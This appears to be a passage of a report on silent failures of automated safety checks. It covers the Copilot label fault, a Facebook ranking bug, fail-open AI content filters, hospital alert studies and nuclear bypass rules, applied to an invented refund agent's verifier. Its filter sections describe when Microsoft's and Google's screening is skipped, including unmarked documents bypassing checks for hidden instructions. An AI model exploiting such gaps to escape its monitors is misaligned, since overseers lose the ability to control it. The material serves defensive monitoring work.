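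Microsoft learned of the fault from its customers. Office365ITPros dates their first reports to 21 January. The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reports that Microsoft issued its first alert on 3 February and a week later gave 21 January as the start of the problem, without making clear whether that was when users first complained or when an update broke the policy. The fault could therefore be older than any published date.

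Copilot failed to apply the policy for at least 13 days before Microsoft logged the problem. Engineers identified the faulty code and began deploying a patch within three hours of that log entry. The patch took more than two weeks to reach everyone, and Microsoft was still monitoring its progress on 19 February. An earlier warning could have cut the total duration of the failure by nearly half, whereas faster diagnosis would have made almost no difference.

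The alert was also easy to overlook because it described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which sounds like a problem with the quality of the summaries. Few people paid attention until the news site BleepingComputer reported the fault two weeks later. Even the writer at Office365ITPros, a site for administrators of this software, whose own system was affected, did not notice the problem until a reader mentioned it in a comment.

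That writer then in effect ran a probe by sending an email labelled "Confidential" about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the contents because of the label. The patch had already arrived, so the test showed only how a working policy behaves. The same test in January would probably have exposed the fault, because a sent email is stored in Sent Items. A test with an email in the inbox would have missed it. A probe of such a policy therefore has to cover each folder, just as the refund shop needs a probe for each rule.

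Microsoft told The Stack that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, and that its data protection policies "remained intact". The first claim is plausible, since the user had written the emails. But an intact policy gave little protection while Copilot failed to follow it, and an administrator who opened the settings would have found the policy switched on. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's question about whether any data had left customers' organisations.

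### Facebook's ranking fault

Facebook's ranking system is supposed to show a post to fewer people, which the company calls downranking, if the post comes close to breaking the rules or if the company's AI systems suspect a violation but need a person to review it. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), based on a leaked internal report, describes a long period in which downranking did not work reliably.

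Engineers noticed the problem in October 2021, when misinformation surged in the News Feed. Accounts that had repeatedly spread misinformation were getting up to 30% more views, when the system should have reduced their reach. The system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The internal report estimated that up to half of all News Feed views had potentially been at risk.

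This resembles the first section's example of a verdict that nothing enforces. Outside fact-checkers had reviewed many of the posts, but the ranking system did not act on their findings. A count of the fact-checkers' verdicts would have looked normal. Facebook's engineers found the fault through its effect on how many people saw the posts.

According to the internal documents, the fault dates from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021, so it was in the software for at least 21 months before anyone detected it. The engineers then spent about five months looking for the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks but kept returning until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. An intermittent fault like this is particularly hard to trace because engineers may mistake a quiet week for a successful repair.

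Meta, which owns Facebook, confirmed the incident but disputed its importance. A spokesperson said the company had detected inconsistent downranking on five occasions, each with small, temporary increases in its internal measurements. He added that the fault had no meaningful long-term effect on those measurements and did not affect posts that qualified for deletion. This does not necessarily contradict the leaked report, because views of a small group of accounts could rise by 30% with hardly any change in figures for the whole network.

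The Verge's account is the only original source besides Meta's statement. Carpenter (2022) retells it in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* without investigating the fault independently. The public would probably never have heard of the fault without the leak. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's civic integrity team, told The Verge that such faults are inevitable in a large system and asked how outsiders would know about them.

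Total views are a slow way to detect a fault in downranking, because they also change with the news. It would be more direct to compare the views of posts marked for demotion with those of similar unmarked posts. If demotion normally halves a post's audience, the ratio of marked to unmarked views would be about 0.5 on busy and quiet days alike, and would rise towards 1 whenever demotion stopped.

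### What products do when a check fails

Vendors document what happens during a timeout or an outage, so this is easier to find out. The table compares Microsoft's filter for Azure OpenAI, as Microsoft documented it in October 2024, with Google's screening service Model Armor, as built into Google's platform for Gemini models in October 2026.

| | Microsoft's filter | Google's Model Armor |
|---|---|---|
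| If the check is unavailable | The request completes unfiltered | The request continues unscreened |
| Sign in the response | An error message in the filter's result | None documented |
| Content it does not screen | Anything processed by Whisper, a speech recognition model | Documents and file uploads, such as PDFs |
| Where operators can look | The filter's result in each response | Google's logging service, which the customer has to enable |

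Both products fail open, but unchecked responses are easier to recognise in Microsoft's because of the error message, which Microsoft advises developers to look for.

A better method is to require positive evidence that the check ran. A basic response that passes Microsoft's filter contains no filtering details. With annotations switched on, the response lists each category of harm, the severity the filter found and whether the filter blocked the content. An application can then treat any response without these annotations as unchecked, much as the repaired password scanner described earlier lets a change through only if it receives a success marker.

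Some content also misses part of the screening even when nothing has failed. Microsoft's filter can check documents for hidden malicious instructions, but only if the developer enables this option and marks which parts of the input are documents. If an application pastes a customer's email into the input without marking it, the filter skips that check for the email, and the log would still show a normal verdict for the request.

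Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* lists three conditions under which the platform skips the Model Armor check and continues: Model Armor is unavailable in the region handling the request, is temporarily unreachable, or has an internal error. Google warns that this can "occasionally" expose unscreened prompts or responses but gives no rate.

The platform handles some configuration errors more strictly. If a request reaches a region that lacks the customer's chosen template, which contains the screening rules, the request fails with an error. But if the region lacks Model Armor altogether, the request goes through unscreened.

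The default settings allow two further gaps. A customer can set a baseline for a whole project, but the standard command for switching it on selects a mode that only inspects traffic, so the baseline blocks nothing until the customer changes the mode. Google calls this baseline a minimum, but a template attached to an individual request overrides it, so an application with a weak template can fall below the baseline while the project's settings still look correct.

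Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from a maker of testing software, warns operators that a successful response without a block signal does not prove that screening ran. It recommends logging skipped and failed checks separately from those that ran and found nothing, which in effect records the could-not-decide verdict from the first section.

Promptfoo's testing tool recognises when Model Armor blocks a prompt, but it treats a blocked response as a general error from the provider. A tester who counts only the recognised blocks could wrongly conclude that response screening has stopped. Google Cloud suggests the simpler test of sending a prompt that breaks the configured rules and confirming that the reply names Model Armor as the reason for the block.

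The software that connects an application to a verifier can change what happens when the verifier fails. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many companies' models, can also call Google's Model Armor. LiteLLM's document *Model Armor* describes a setting that controls whether a request fails when the check has an error. Model Armor can therefore be fail-open in one application and fail-closed in another.

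That setting also covers attachments that Model Armor cannot scan. A developer who chooses fail-open to keep the service running through brief outages would also let through every attachment of an unsupported file type, even when there is no outage.

### Choosing between fail-open and fail-closed

The choice matters only if the software notices that the check has failed. Fail-closed design would probably not have helped in any of the three cases above, because OpenAI had deliberately left out its classifiers, and nothing in the accounts of the Copilot and Facebook faults suggests that the software reported an error it could have acted on. Fail-closed design handles crashes and timeouts, but it does not replace probes or comparisons with actual outcomes.

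The main argument for fail-open is availability. If the refund shop's verifier is available 99.9% of the time, about 3,650 of the 3.65 million refunds a year come up while it is down. A fail-closed shop delays all of them, although only about 18 are wrongful. In some services, such as the mental-health chatbot discussed earlier, stopping is itself harmful.

The advantage of failing closed is that none of those 18 refunds goes out unchecked. Fail-closed outages are also usually shorter, because staff hear about them sooner.

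A simple calculation combines these considerations. Let p be the share of decisions that are violations, H the cost of one violation that goes out unchecked, and c the cost of holding up one legitimate decision. If an outage lasts a time Tₒ under fail-open and T꜀ under fail-closed, and decisions arrive at a steady rate, fail-open costs less when

Tₒ × p × H < T꜀ × (1 − p) × c

which can be rearranged as

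H/c < ((1 − p)/p) × (T꜀/Tₒ)

If fail-open and fail-closed outages lasted equally long, the limit at the shop would be 0.995/0.005, or 199, so fail-open would be cheaper as long as a wrongful refund cost less than 199 times as much as a delay. The next table takes into account that fail-open outages last longer. It assumes that staff notice a fail-closed outage at once, that a fail-open outage starts on average halfway between two probes, and that repairs take 30 minutes in both designs.

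| Time between probes | Average fail-open outage | Fail-open is cheaper if H/c is below |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 35 minutes | 171 |
| One day | 12.5 hours | 8 |
| One week | 84.5 hours | 1.2 |

Suppose a wrongful refund costs the shop £60, and a 30-minute delay costs it 20p in extra customer service. The ratio is 300, so the shop should fail closed whichever probe interval it uses. If its software rejects refunds during an outage instead of holding them, and each rejection costs £5 because the customer has to start again, the ratio falls to 12. Failing open is then cheaper with probes every ten minutes, but not with daily probes.

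The best choice can therefore depend on details that have little to do with ethics, such as whether the shop has a queue for held refunds. A company that finds failing closed too expensive may do better to build such a queue than to let unchecked decisions through.

For a rule that blocks only one decision in 100,000, the limit with ten-minute probes is about 86,000. If a delay costs 20p, fail-open is cheaper unless a violation costs more than about £17,000. The rarity of violations therefore favours fail-open only if the harm is modest. Serious injury or the release of a patient's records could easily cost more than £17,000, and many people would object to putting a price on such harms.

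The calculation also assumes that violations are no more common during an outage than at other times. This is reasonable for honest mistakes, but p may rise sharply if fraudsters can tell when the verifier is down or can overload it themselves. Failing closed lets anyone who can disable the verifier stop the service, but a shop that expects fraud would usually rather suspend refunds for half an hour than issue them unchecked.

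Fail-open is therefore reasonable when violations do little harm or staff can reverse them, the system marks every unchecked decision, and someone will quickly notice that the verifier has stopped. Fail-closed is reasonable when the harm is serious or permanent and the system can hold decisions safely or pass them to a person. Frequent outages make fail-closed less safe, because frustrated staff may switch the verifier off to restore service.

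A system can also fail open at first and then fail closed. The shop could let through its first 200 unchecked decisions, which take about 29 minutes and include one wrongful refund on average, and then hold all further decisions until the verifier is running again. The counter for this limit has to keep working when the verifier stops, so it belongs at the enforcement point.

The choice can also differ between rules. The simple check on the receiving account should rarely be unavailable, so failing closed would cause little disruption. The language model that checks messages about legal rights is more likely to time out. When it does, the shop could replace the agent's message with a standard text that a lawyer has already approved, so the customer still gets an answer.

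## Hospital studies of alerts that stopped firing

When a doctor prescribes a drug or opens a patient's chart, the hospital's clinical decision support software compares the record with a set of rules and displays an alert if something looks dangerous or overdue. If a rule stops working, the doctor sees no alert, just as if the prescription were safe. Hospitals log their alerts, often for years, so researchers can later work out when one stopped firing. These alerts are probably the best-studied automated checks that fail silently.

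### Four malfunctions at one hospital

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four faulty alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They fitted a trend to each alert's normal daily counts, allowing for quieter weekends, and used it to estimate how many alerts were missing or extra.

| Alert | Cause | Duration | Who noticed | Estimated effect |
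|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed but the rule did not | Over three years | A researcher giving a demonstration | 9,774 missing alerts |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two faulty conditions to the rule | 850 days | Researchers reading graphs, after it had ended | 176,708 missing alerts |
| Reminders throughout the system | Software upgrade | A few days | Many users, at once | 859,182 extra alerts |
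| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart patients | An outside service stopped recognising these drugs | 19 days | Users, almost at once | 69,592 extra alerts |

Amiodarone treats irregular heartbeats but often harms the thyroid, so the hospital wants patients to have a thyroid test every year. The alert follows a simple rule:

on amiodarone for at least a year, and no thyroid test in the past year ⇒ suggest a test

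In November 2009, amiodarone's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the alert rule. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients had the new code, but the alert would not have appeared in their first year of treatment even if the rule had been updated. The count looked normal for a year, then fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. Over the whole period, the alert fired 23,519 times, about 29% fewer than expected.

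In February 2013, Adam Wright tried to show the alert to an audience, and it failed to fire for several test patients. The hospital fixed it the next day. The demonstration had accidentally served as a probe, but it could have missed the fault, because a test patient created before November 2009 would have carried the old code and triggered the alert as usual. Probes of a refund verifier can become outdated in the same way, so testers should build them from recent requests.

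The discovery prompted Wright's team to graph all 201 active alerts. The alert for lead tests in two-year-olds, which Massachusetts law requires, had suddenly begun firing less often in 2009, then stopped, and resumed in 2011. The equivalent alerts for children aged one, three and four kept firing throughout.

The cause was hard to reconstruct. Staff were supposed to record every edit in a separate database, but it listed no change to this rule since 2006. An automatic log showed that someone had edited the rule, but a software fault had made the order and dates of the edits unrecoverable. The researchers had old backup tapes restored and found two extra conditions in the rule, on the child's sex and smoking status, with no values for the software to match. The software treated the empty conditions as false, so the rule could never fire. The editor may have meant to change a different rule.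 Someone later removed the conditions, again without recording the edit.

The alert normally fired about 208 times a day, so the block-rate test described earlier would have exposed the fault within a day or two. The test would have taken far longer to detect the slow decline in amiodarone alerts.

The two noisy malfunctions were obvious. In one, after the software upgrade, the system recommended a mammogram and a cervical smear for a healthy two-month-old boy. In the other, a drug classification service began reporting, after a restart, that no drugs belonged to the group that includes aspirin. The alert recommends such a drug for heart patients who are not taking one, so it began appearing for patients who already were. Finding the cause took several weeks, even with users complaining.

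With the same empty list, a rule that warned about patients who *do* take aspirin would not have fired. The effect of an empty list depends on whether the rule uses the list to find problems or to make exceptions. At the refund shop, an empty list of staff approvals would block every large refund, but an empty list of stolen accounts would let refunds to those accounts go through without an alert.

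All four cases come from one hospital that had written its own record software. The counts are also higher than the number of patients affected, because the same alert can fire several times during one visit.

### How common malfunctions are

Wright and colleagues sent a survey to a mailing list for chief medical information officers, the people in charge of clinical software, to see whether other hospitals had similar problems. Of the 29 who replied, 27 (93%) had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 (66%) had them at least once a year. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were "not very" or "not at all" confident.

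Most had relied on people to notice malfunctions. Twenty-four had heard about malfunctions from users, and 14 had spotted one while using the system themselves. Only nine had found any through ongoing testing, and six by reviewing reports on how the alerts performed. At Brigham and Women's, users often knew about malfunctions that the software developers and safety leaders had never heard of.

The 93% figure is weak evidence about hospitals in general. Officers who had dealt with a malfunction had more reason to reply, and Wright's team did not claim that the sample was representative. But the survey misses malfunctions that nobody noticed, so the two officers who answered "never" may have had excellent software or may have
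monitored it poorly.

### What causes alerts to malfunction

In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018), Wright, Ai and colleagues classified 68 cases from 14 American healthcare organisations. They collected the cases through 92 interviews at five organisations, an online form, logs of how often alerts fired, and the comments doctors type when they override an alert. The last column of the table gives invented counterparts at the refund shop.

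| Cause | Cases | Counterpart at the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Rule built incorrectly | 14 | Someone types a limit of £1,000 instead of £100 |
| Rule designed incorrectly | 11 | The designer forgets refunds paid as store credit |
| New code or term that the rule does not know | 10 | The payment system adds a new type of refund |
| Defect in the record software | 10 | An upgrade of the agent's software corrupts a rule |
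| Moving rules between development, test and live systems | 7 | A rule goes live without its list of accounts |
| Changed values or units | 6 | Amounts arrive in pounds, but the limit is in pence |
| Failure of an outside service | 4 | A fraud database returns nothing |
| Alert text that does not match the rule | 3 | The agent receives the wrong reason for a block |
| Rule switched on or off by mistake | 2 | A rule for the Christmas season stays off |
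| Change to a component that several rules share | 1 | Editing a list for one rule breaks another |

Many of these faults began outside the rule. For example, pharmacies and laboratories often control their own codes and may change them without telling the people who maintain the alerts. Other faults came from routine staffing. One hospital relied on an employee to switch on its flu vaccine reminder every year, and in two years that person was on leave and the reminder stayed off.

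In 33 of the 68 cases an alert fired when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to fire when it should have. The rest displayed the wrong text or slowed the system down. Missing alerts are probably more common than these figures suggest, because users reported 37 of the cases and are much more likely to notice a wrong alert than a missing one.

In 37 cases, the alert had never worked correctly in live use. Better testing before release would have caught some of these, but a rule can pass its tests and still fail because the live system has different settings. Several organisations prohibited tests in the live system, which made such failures harder to discover. A refund shop with the same policy could not run the probes described earlier.

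An analyst discovered one silent failure by examining a rule's inputs rather than its outputs. The rule suggested blood tests for patients on carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, and relied on a list of brands. Prescriptions for one listed brand fell suddenly because doctors had switched to a new brand that was missing from the list. At the refund shop, a sudden fall in one type of payment could similarly reveal that refunds now arrive under a name the verifier does not recognise.

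### Reading a series of daily alert counts

Change-point methods look for the day on which a series of counts began to behave differently. In its simplest form, a Poisson change-point model assumes that daily counts vary randomly around a steady average, as they do when alerts occur independently. It then asks whether two averages, one before day k and one after, explain the counts much better than a single average. Let S₁ and S₂ be the total counts before and after the split, m₁ and m₂ the daily averages, and S and m the total and average for the whole series. The improvement is

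G(k) = S₁ ln m₁ + S₂ ln m₂ − S ln m

The counts are e^G times as likely with two averages as with one. The software calculates G for every possible day and reports the day with the highest value if it exceeds a threshold. The threshold has to be fairly high because, among many days, one will usually look unusual by chance.

Suppose the refund verifier blocks 50 refunds a day for ten days, then 40 on the eleventh because a new nightly job bypasses it. The ratio e^G is only about 2.7, so the drop could easily be chance. After ten days at 40, the ratio is about 260. If the verifier stopped completely, a single day without blocks would give a ratio above 10²⁰. Like the simpler block-rate test, the method detects a complete stop quickly and a partial one slowly, but it also estimates when the fault began. Engineers can use that date to decide which upgrade or edit to examine first.

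Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, tested six statistical methods on four alerts known to have malfunctioned at Brigham and Women's Hospital. Five of the methods found the faults in the lead-screening alert and in one recommending pneumococcal vaccine for adults with weakened immune systems. These five included a Poisson change-point model and ARIMA, which predicts each alert count from earlier ones and flags large errors. The sixth method, E-Divisive with Median, found the fault in the amiodarone alert. It compares medians, which a few extreme days barely affect. The study's abstract includes no successful detection for the fourth alert, which concerned aspirin, and no count of false alarms.

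Ray's team knew that each alert had malfunctioned, but a hospital would have to search hundreds of alerts without knowing whether any had. A complete record also contains clues that a hospital would not have during the malfunction. The amiodarone counts jumped when the hospital repaired the rule in 2013, so a method could flag that series because of the repair without detecting the decline. The useful measure for operators would be the number of days each method would have taken to raise an alarm after the fault began, using only the counts available by then.

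False alarms add up across a large set of rules. If a hospital tested 201 alerts every day and each test had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, it would get about 73 false alarms a year. With four real malfunctions a year, all of them detected, about one alarm in twenty would be genuine. Deliberate changes can also trigger alarms. When Wright and colleagues graphed alert counts from five record systems for their classification, they found that some sudden drops occurred because staff had switched alerts off on purpose, permanently or for a season. The monitoring software could ignore these drops if staff kept an up-to-date record of authorised changes.

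Monitoring has worked in live use too. One hospital sent its orders for scans to an outside service that judged whether they were appropriate. A connection fault kept the service's answers from arriving for four days. Doctors saw no alerts, and nobody complained. Automated monitoring caught the failure because the number of alerts had fallen from over 1,000 a day to zero.

Change-point methods cannot detect a rule that was broken from the start, because its alert counts never change. More than half of the 68 classified cases were of this kind. Probes can find such a rule on its first day.

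### Faults too small to show in the counts

Some malfunctions stop an alert for only a few patients. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which software ignored or mishandled the way a patient takes a drug, such as by mouth or as eye drops. In three of these cases, alerts failed to appear.

One alert suggests treatment to smokers who are not already receiving any. It relied on a list of drugs for quitting smoking, which included varenicline tablets. In 2021, American regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When the spray entered the hospital's drug database, the software automatically added it to the list, so the alert stopped firing for smokers who used the spray for their eyes. One of the researchers found the fault after he saw a Facebook advertisement for the spray and wondered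 whether his organisation's lists included it.

Several organisations had a similar fault in alerts recommending beta-blockers for heart patients. Their lists of beta-blockers included timolol eye drops, which treat glaucoma, so patients using the drops appeared to be treated already. In the third silent case, a setting suppressed warnings about duplicate drugs whenever the patient took them by different routes. This is reasonable for a shampoo and a tablet, but it also suppressed warnings about taking two blood thinners, one by mouth and one by injection.

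In three of the noisy cases, the hospitals learned of the fault from comments that doctors typed while overriding the alert, such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!" Doctors can't report a missing alert this way, because the comment box appears only with the alert.

Nobody had edited the smoking rule, and the total number of alerts would hardly have changed. A probe would have caught the fault only if the tester had thought of a smoker with dry eyes. Wright and colleagues recommend searching for lists that contain both whole-body and local forms of a drug, because such lists are often wrong. They also suggest an automatic notice whenever a known drug comes out in a new form.

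The refund shop's rule on large refunds has the same weakness, because it exempts refunds that a person has approved. If new software added an "auto-approved" status and filed it under "approved", the verifier would start letting large auto-approved refunds through. The shop should therefore review its exemptions whenever a new status appears.

### Screening alerts at the Mayo Clinic

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined a much larger set of alerts at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Between January and June 2023, its hospitals recorded 51.1 million alert events from about 3,125 different alerts. Most of these events were either hidden from users or could be ignored without stopping work. The researchers focused on about 1,500 interruptive alerts, which halt users until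 they respond.

They ranked these alerts by how often users overrode them, first for the whole group and then by hospital, department and profession. They also looked for alerts whose frequency had at least doubled or halved. A panel of more than thirty specialists then discussed why staff overrode the most frequently overridden ones, and focus groups investigated an alert that the panel did not recognise.

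Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight had been stable over the six months, with staff overriding them about 95% of the time. The other three had risen sharply. One of those three warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. The technical group found no error in its logic and no change to the software. The alert had surged around the time the clinic ended universal masking for COVID-19, and the researchers also found problems with its design and with staff culture.

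This method is efficient for finding alerts that waste people's time, but it is poorly suited to finding silent failures. An alert that never fires is never overridden, so it ends up at the bottom of the ranking. Analysts could use the same data to find silent failures if they ranked alerts by how far each had fallen below its usual frequency. They would still have to investigate each change because, as the masking example shows, the counts can change sharply while the software works as designed.

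### Applying the findings to AI verifiers

The causes of these alert failures apply to AI verifiers better than the studies' other findings do. An AI verifier with written rules is the same kind of software as a hospital alert and depends in the same way on codes, lists, units and outside services that other people control. The 67 empty safety checks described in the first section failed in much the same way as the lead alert, because the software looked for a value that wasn't there and kept running.

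Complaints will probably also be mostly about excessive blocking, so the shop should use them to find that problem and rely on probes and counts to find missing blocks.

A survey of 29 hospital officers cannot indicate how often the refund verifier's three rules will fail, because a hospital may maintain thousands of alerts that depend on constantly changing lists of drugs and tests.

The consequences of a missing hospital alert also differ from those of a missing check on the refund agent. Hospital alerts mostly advise a trained person, who may order the thyroid test without a reminder, but the refund agent works without such a person. The studies counted missing alerts but did not establish how many patients came to harm, and the 2018 classification left out clinical impact for lack of data.

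Alert counts may also be steadier than a verifier's block counts. A hospital's patients change slowly, but a company can replace its agent's language model overnight, and the new model may propose far fewer wrongful refunds. Blocks would then drop suddenly, and a change-point method would raise an alarm even though the verifier was working. Running probes right after every model change would show whether the agent had improved or the verifier had stopped.

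The hospital studies are less useful for verifiers that use a language model as the judge, because the alerts in the detailed cases followed fixed rules. A language model might still work after a change that would break a written rule, such as a renamed field, but it can also begin to miss certain kinds of case while handling the rest correctly.

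## Rules for showing operators that a safety function is bypassed

Unless someone records the change, a hospital can't tell whether staff switched an alert off on purpose or it broke. US nuclear regulations go beyond records and require many plants to automatically show control room operators that a safety system is out of service. Oil, gas and chemical companies follow detailed rules for switching protections off, while the main law on AI mostly requires logs.

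Engineers and regulators wrote the rules for bypass indication after accidents and near misses. The rules are a different kind of evidence from experiments or case reports, and hardly anyone has tested whether operators who follow them notice a bypass sooner.

### The closed valves at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that normally supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania stopped. Emergency pumps started automatically, but a closed valve on each of the two emergency lines blocked the water. Someone had probably left the valves closed after a test two days earlier. An operator discovered the closed valves after eight minutes and opened them.

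The control room had a light for each valve. A maintenance tag covered one light, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident could not explain why the operators missed the other. It concluded that the eight minutes without water added to the confusion but had no significant effect on the outcome. One reason the reactor core melted was that another valve had stuck open and the operators did not realise it.

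The case is therefore weak evidence that a better indicator would have prevented the accident. But it shows that a light for each component may not be enough, because an operator had to notice the two valve lights among hundreds of others and work out that the whole emergency supply was unavailable.

### What US nuclear plants must indicate

The US nuclear regulator published advice on showing operators that a safety function is bypassed in Regulatory Guide 1.47 (1973). After Three Mile Island it added a binding rule, which NRC's *Acceptance Criteria and Guidelines for Instrumentation and Control Systems Important to Safety* (1997) quotes: "Provide for automatic indication of the bypassed and operable status of safety systems." The rule applies directly to applications approved after 16 February 1982.

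The guide is not binding. It describes one acceptable way to comply, according to NRC's *Notice of Issuance of Regulatory Guide* (2010), which announced the guide's only revision so far. The guide relies on IEEE 603, an engineering standard for nuclear safety systems. In November 2015, NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* found no reason to change the guide. NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1251, Revision 1* (2025) proposes a new version of a related guide on the same standard, but it is a draft for public comment.

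NRC's *Information Systems Important to Safety* (2016) specifies that the indication must cover at least the system that shuts down the reactor, the system that starts emergency equipment, and certain valves and interlocks. The indicator must also be independent, so that a fault in it cannot plausibly disable the protection it reports on.

*Bypassed and Inoperable Status Indication for Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems* (Schwencer, 1984), a letter to the owner of the River Bend plant in Louisiana, Gulf States Utilities, explains how the regulator applied the guide. Indication must be automatic if periodic tests put a safety system out of action more than once a year. For less frequent bypasses, an operator may switch on the indicator by hand.

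The main dispute was about support systems. A standby system supplied cooling water to River Bend's emergency diesel generators and to emergency cooling equipment. If someone bypassed part of that system, the control room did not automatically show that the equipment depending on it was also unavailable. Schwencer required an indication for every safety system that had lost essential support, even if the support system had its own indicator. Otherwise operators would have to remember which equipment depended on which, possibly during an emergency.

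Gulf States objected that the generator could still run on the plant's normal water supply. The regulator's staff agreed that it might, but the plant's safety analysis assumed that an accident could coincide with a loss of outside power, which would make the normal supply unreliable. The staff accepted a separate "degraded" status for a system that still worked but depended on equipment not qualified for emergencies. The control room also had to display this status continuously.

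Gulf States seemed willing to add lights that operators would switch on, following a procedure, when a system was degraded. The staff wanted automatic lights because they had found that people often made mistakes when updating status boards by hand. Operators were removing systems from service incorrectly, or returning them before they worked, at a rate the staff considered excessive, even though plants had to have a second person check the work.

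They accepted that automating every indication was impractical. Where an indication was not automated, it could be enough for operators to set the indicator by hand and test the system before returning it to service.

### Evidence that the indicators help

*Safety system status monitoring*, a Pacific Northwest Laboratory study, reviewed how control-room operators kept track of safety systems. It found shortcomings even in some equipment and procedures that plants had put in place to meet the regulator's guidelines. A report of the same name, which Schwencer attached to his letter, concluded that existing monitoring systems helped operators but none reduced errors in every task.

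That report set out twelve criteria for a better system. For example, the system should show how removing one component affects each safety system, let an operator quickly find the component responsible, and leave out irrelevant information. The criteria came from an analysis of operators' tasks and errors, not from a trial comparing control rooms with and without the new system.

The regulator also considered whether to require the indicators at 71 older plants. NRC's *Control Room Design* assumed that they would reduce operator error by about 2% on average, while warning that the true figure could vary widely. It estimated that this would lower the frequency of core melts by 8.7 × 10⁻⁷ a year at a typical pressurised-water reactor and 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ at a typical boiling-water reactor. With 47 plants of the first type running for another 28 years and 24 of the second for another 25, the expected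 number of core melts prevented is

47 × 28 × 8.7 × 10⁻⁷ + 24 × 25 × 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 0.0014

or about one chance in 700 of preventing a single core melt. The estimated cost was $48.6 million. The regulator gave the question medium priority and closed it without new requirements.

This result depends almost entirely on the assumed 2% reduction in errors. A 10% reduction would make the benefit roughly five times as large. The estimate also reflects the protection that reactors already have, so it is of little use for judging the value of an indicator on a refund verifier that is the shop's only check.

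### Nuclear rules on who may bypass what

Guidance from NRC (2007) allows only qualified staff to bypass a safety function, and only with the control-room operator's permission. The operator, who will have to manage without the protection, therefore knows about the bypass before it starts.

Some protections would interfere with particular phases of operation, such as reactor startup, so operators may bypass them during those phases. The equipment must then remove the bypass automatically. This prevents the most ordinary failure, forgetting to switch the protection back on.

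A nuclear bypass also usually leaves some protection in place. Suppose four sensors measure the pressure in a reactor, and any two can shut it down. If technicians bypass one sensor, any two of the remaining three can still shut it down. If each sensor has an independent 1% chance of failing to respond, the chance of a missed shutdown rises 75-fold, from about 0.0004% to 0.03%, which is still small. The refund shop has only one verifier, so a complete bypass lets every wrongful refund through. It therefore needs stricter rules on bypasses than a plant with spare sensors, or a second check to use during a bypass.

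### Bypasses in the process industries

IEC 61511 is the international standard for automatic safety systems in oil, gas and chemical plants. Under the clauses quoted in Schneider Electric's *Bypasses by any name are risky. Time for a rethink?*, a company that disables or weakens such a system for repair or testing must use compensating measures, which are temporary substitutes for the missing protection. For example, if technicians bypass an automatic high-pressure shutdown, the plant might run at a lower pressure while someone watches the gauge. The company must also set limits for the bypass, such as how long it may last.

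According to the engineering website Instrumentation Tools, the rest of the clause requires operators to know what to do before and during the bypass, what to do before removing it, and the maximum time allowed. The company must review this information regularly.

Instrumentation Tools also recommends a key or password on every bypass switch, and an alarm, a procedure or both to make the bypass known. It advises companies to put the bypass through their formal process for approving changes and to consider whether other protections against the same danger are also out of service. Protective functions in a plant's ordinary control system should, it says, be out of service for no more than 14 days. These recommendations come from a trade website and carry less weight than the standard.

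A 14-day limit suits equipment that seldom has to act. If a dangerous event happens once a year on average, the chance of one during a 14-day bypass is about 4%. The refund verifier has to stop fifty wrongful refunds a day, so a bypass of that length would let about 700 through. To keep the risk of a wrongful refund at 4%, the shop would have to limit a bypass to about a minute. For the rule that blocks one decision in 100,000, the limit would be about nine hours for the same risk. Time limits should therefore depend on how often a rule has to act and how much harm a violation would do.

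### AI rules: mostly logs

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Companies that use it must monitor how it operates and keep the logs they control for at least six months. The design must allow the people overseeing the system to notice anomalies and malfunctions and to stop it.

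The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk under either heading.

The Act does not expressly require a sign that a check is off. A company could reasonably argue that a stopped verifier is a malfunction and that people cannot notice it without such a sign, but the Act leaves the method open. The logging duty alone gives little protection during a bypass, because staff on duty need to know immediately that the verifier has stopped, while a log helps investigators establish this later.

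Of these texts, therefore, only the US nuclear rule expressly requires automatic indication of a bypass. The quoted clauses of IEC 61511 require operators to have information about a bypass, but they cover procedures more than displays.

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for safety cases that cover monitoring could lead to stricter practice, though it is not law. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the argument depends on a monitor, it should explain how staff would know that the monitor had stopped.

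### A bypass flag for the refund verifier

The shop can apply these rules by giving its verifier a bypass flag with four states.

| State | Evidence | What happens to refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The verifier blocked a probe within the last 20 minutes, and the bank's payments match its verdicts | Refunds go out if the verdict is "allow" |
| Degraded | Every rule still runs, but one depends on a backup, such as yesterday's list of stolen accounts | Refunds go out, and staff see which rule is affected |
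| Bypassed | Someone has approved a bypass, or payments are going out without verdicts | An approved bypass sets the conditions; otherwise the shop holds refunds |
| Unknown | There is no recent evidence that the verifier works | The shop holds refunds, as in an unapproved bypass |

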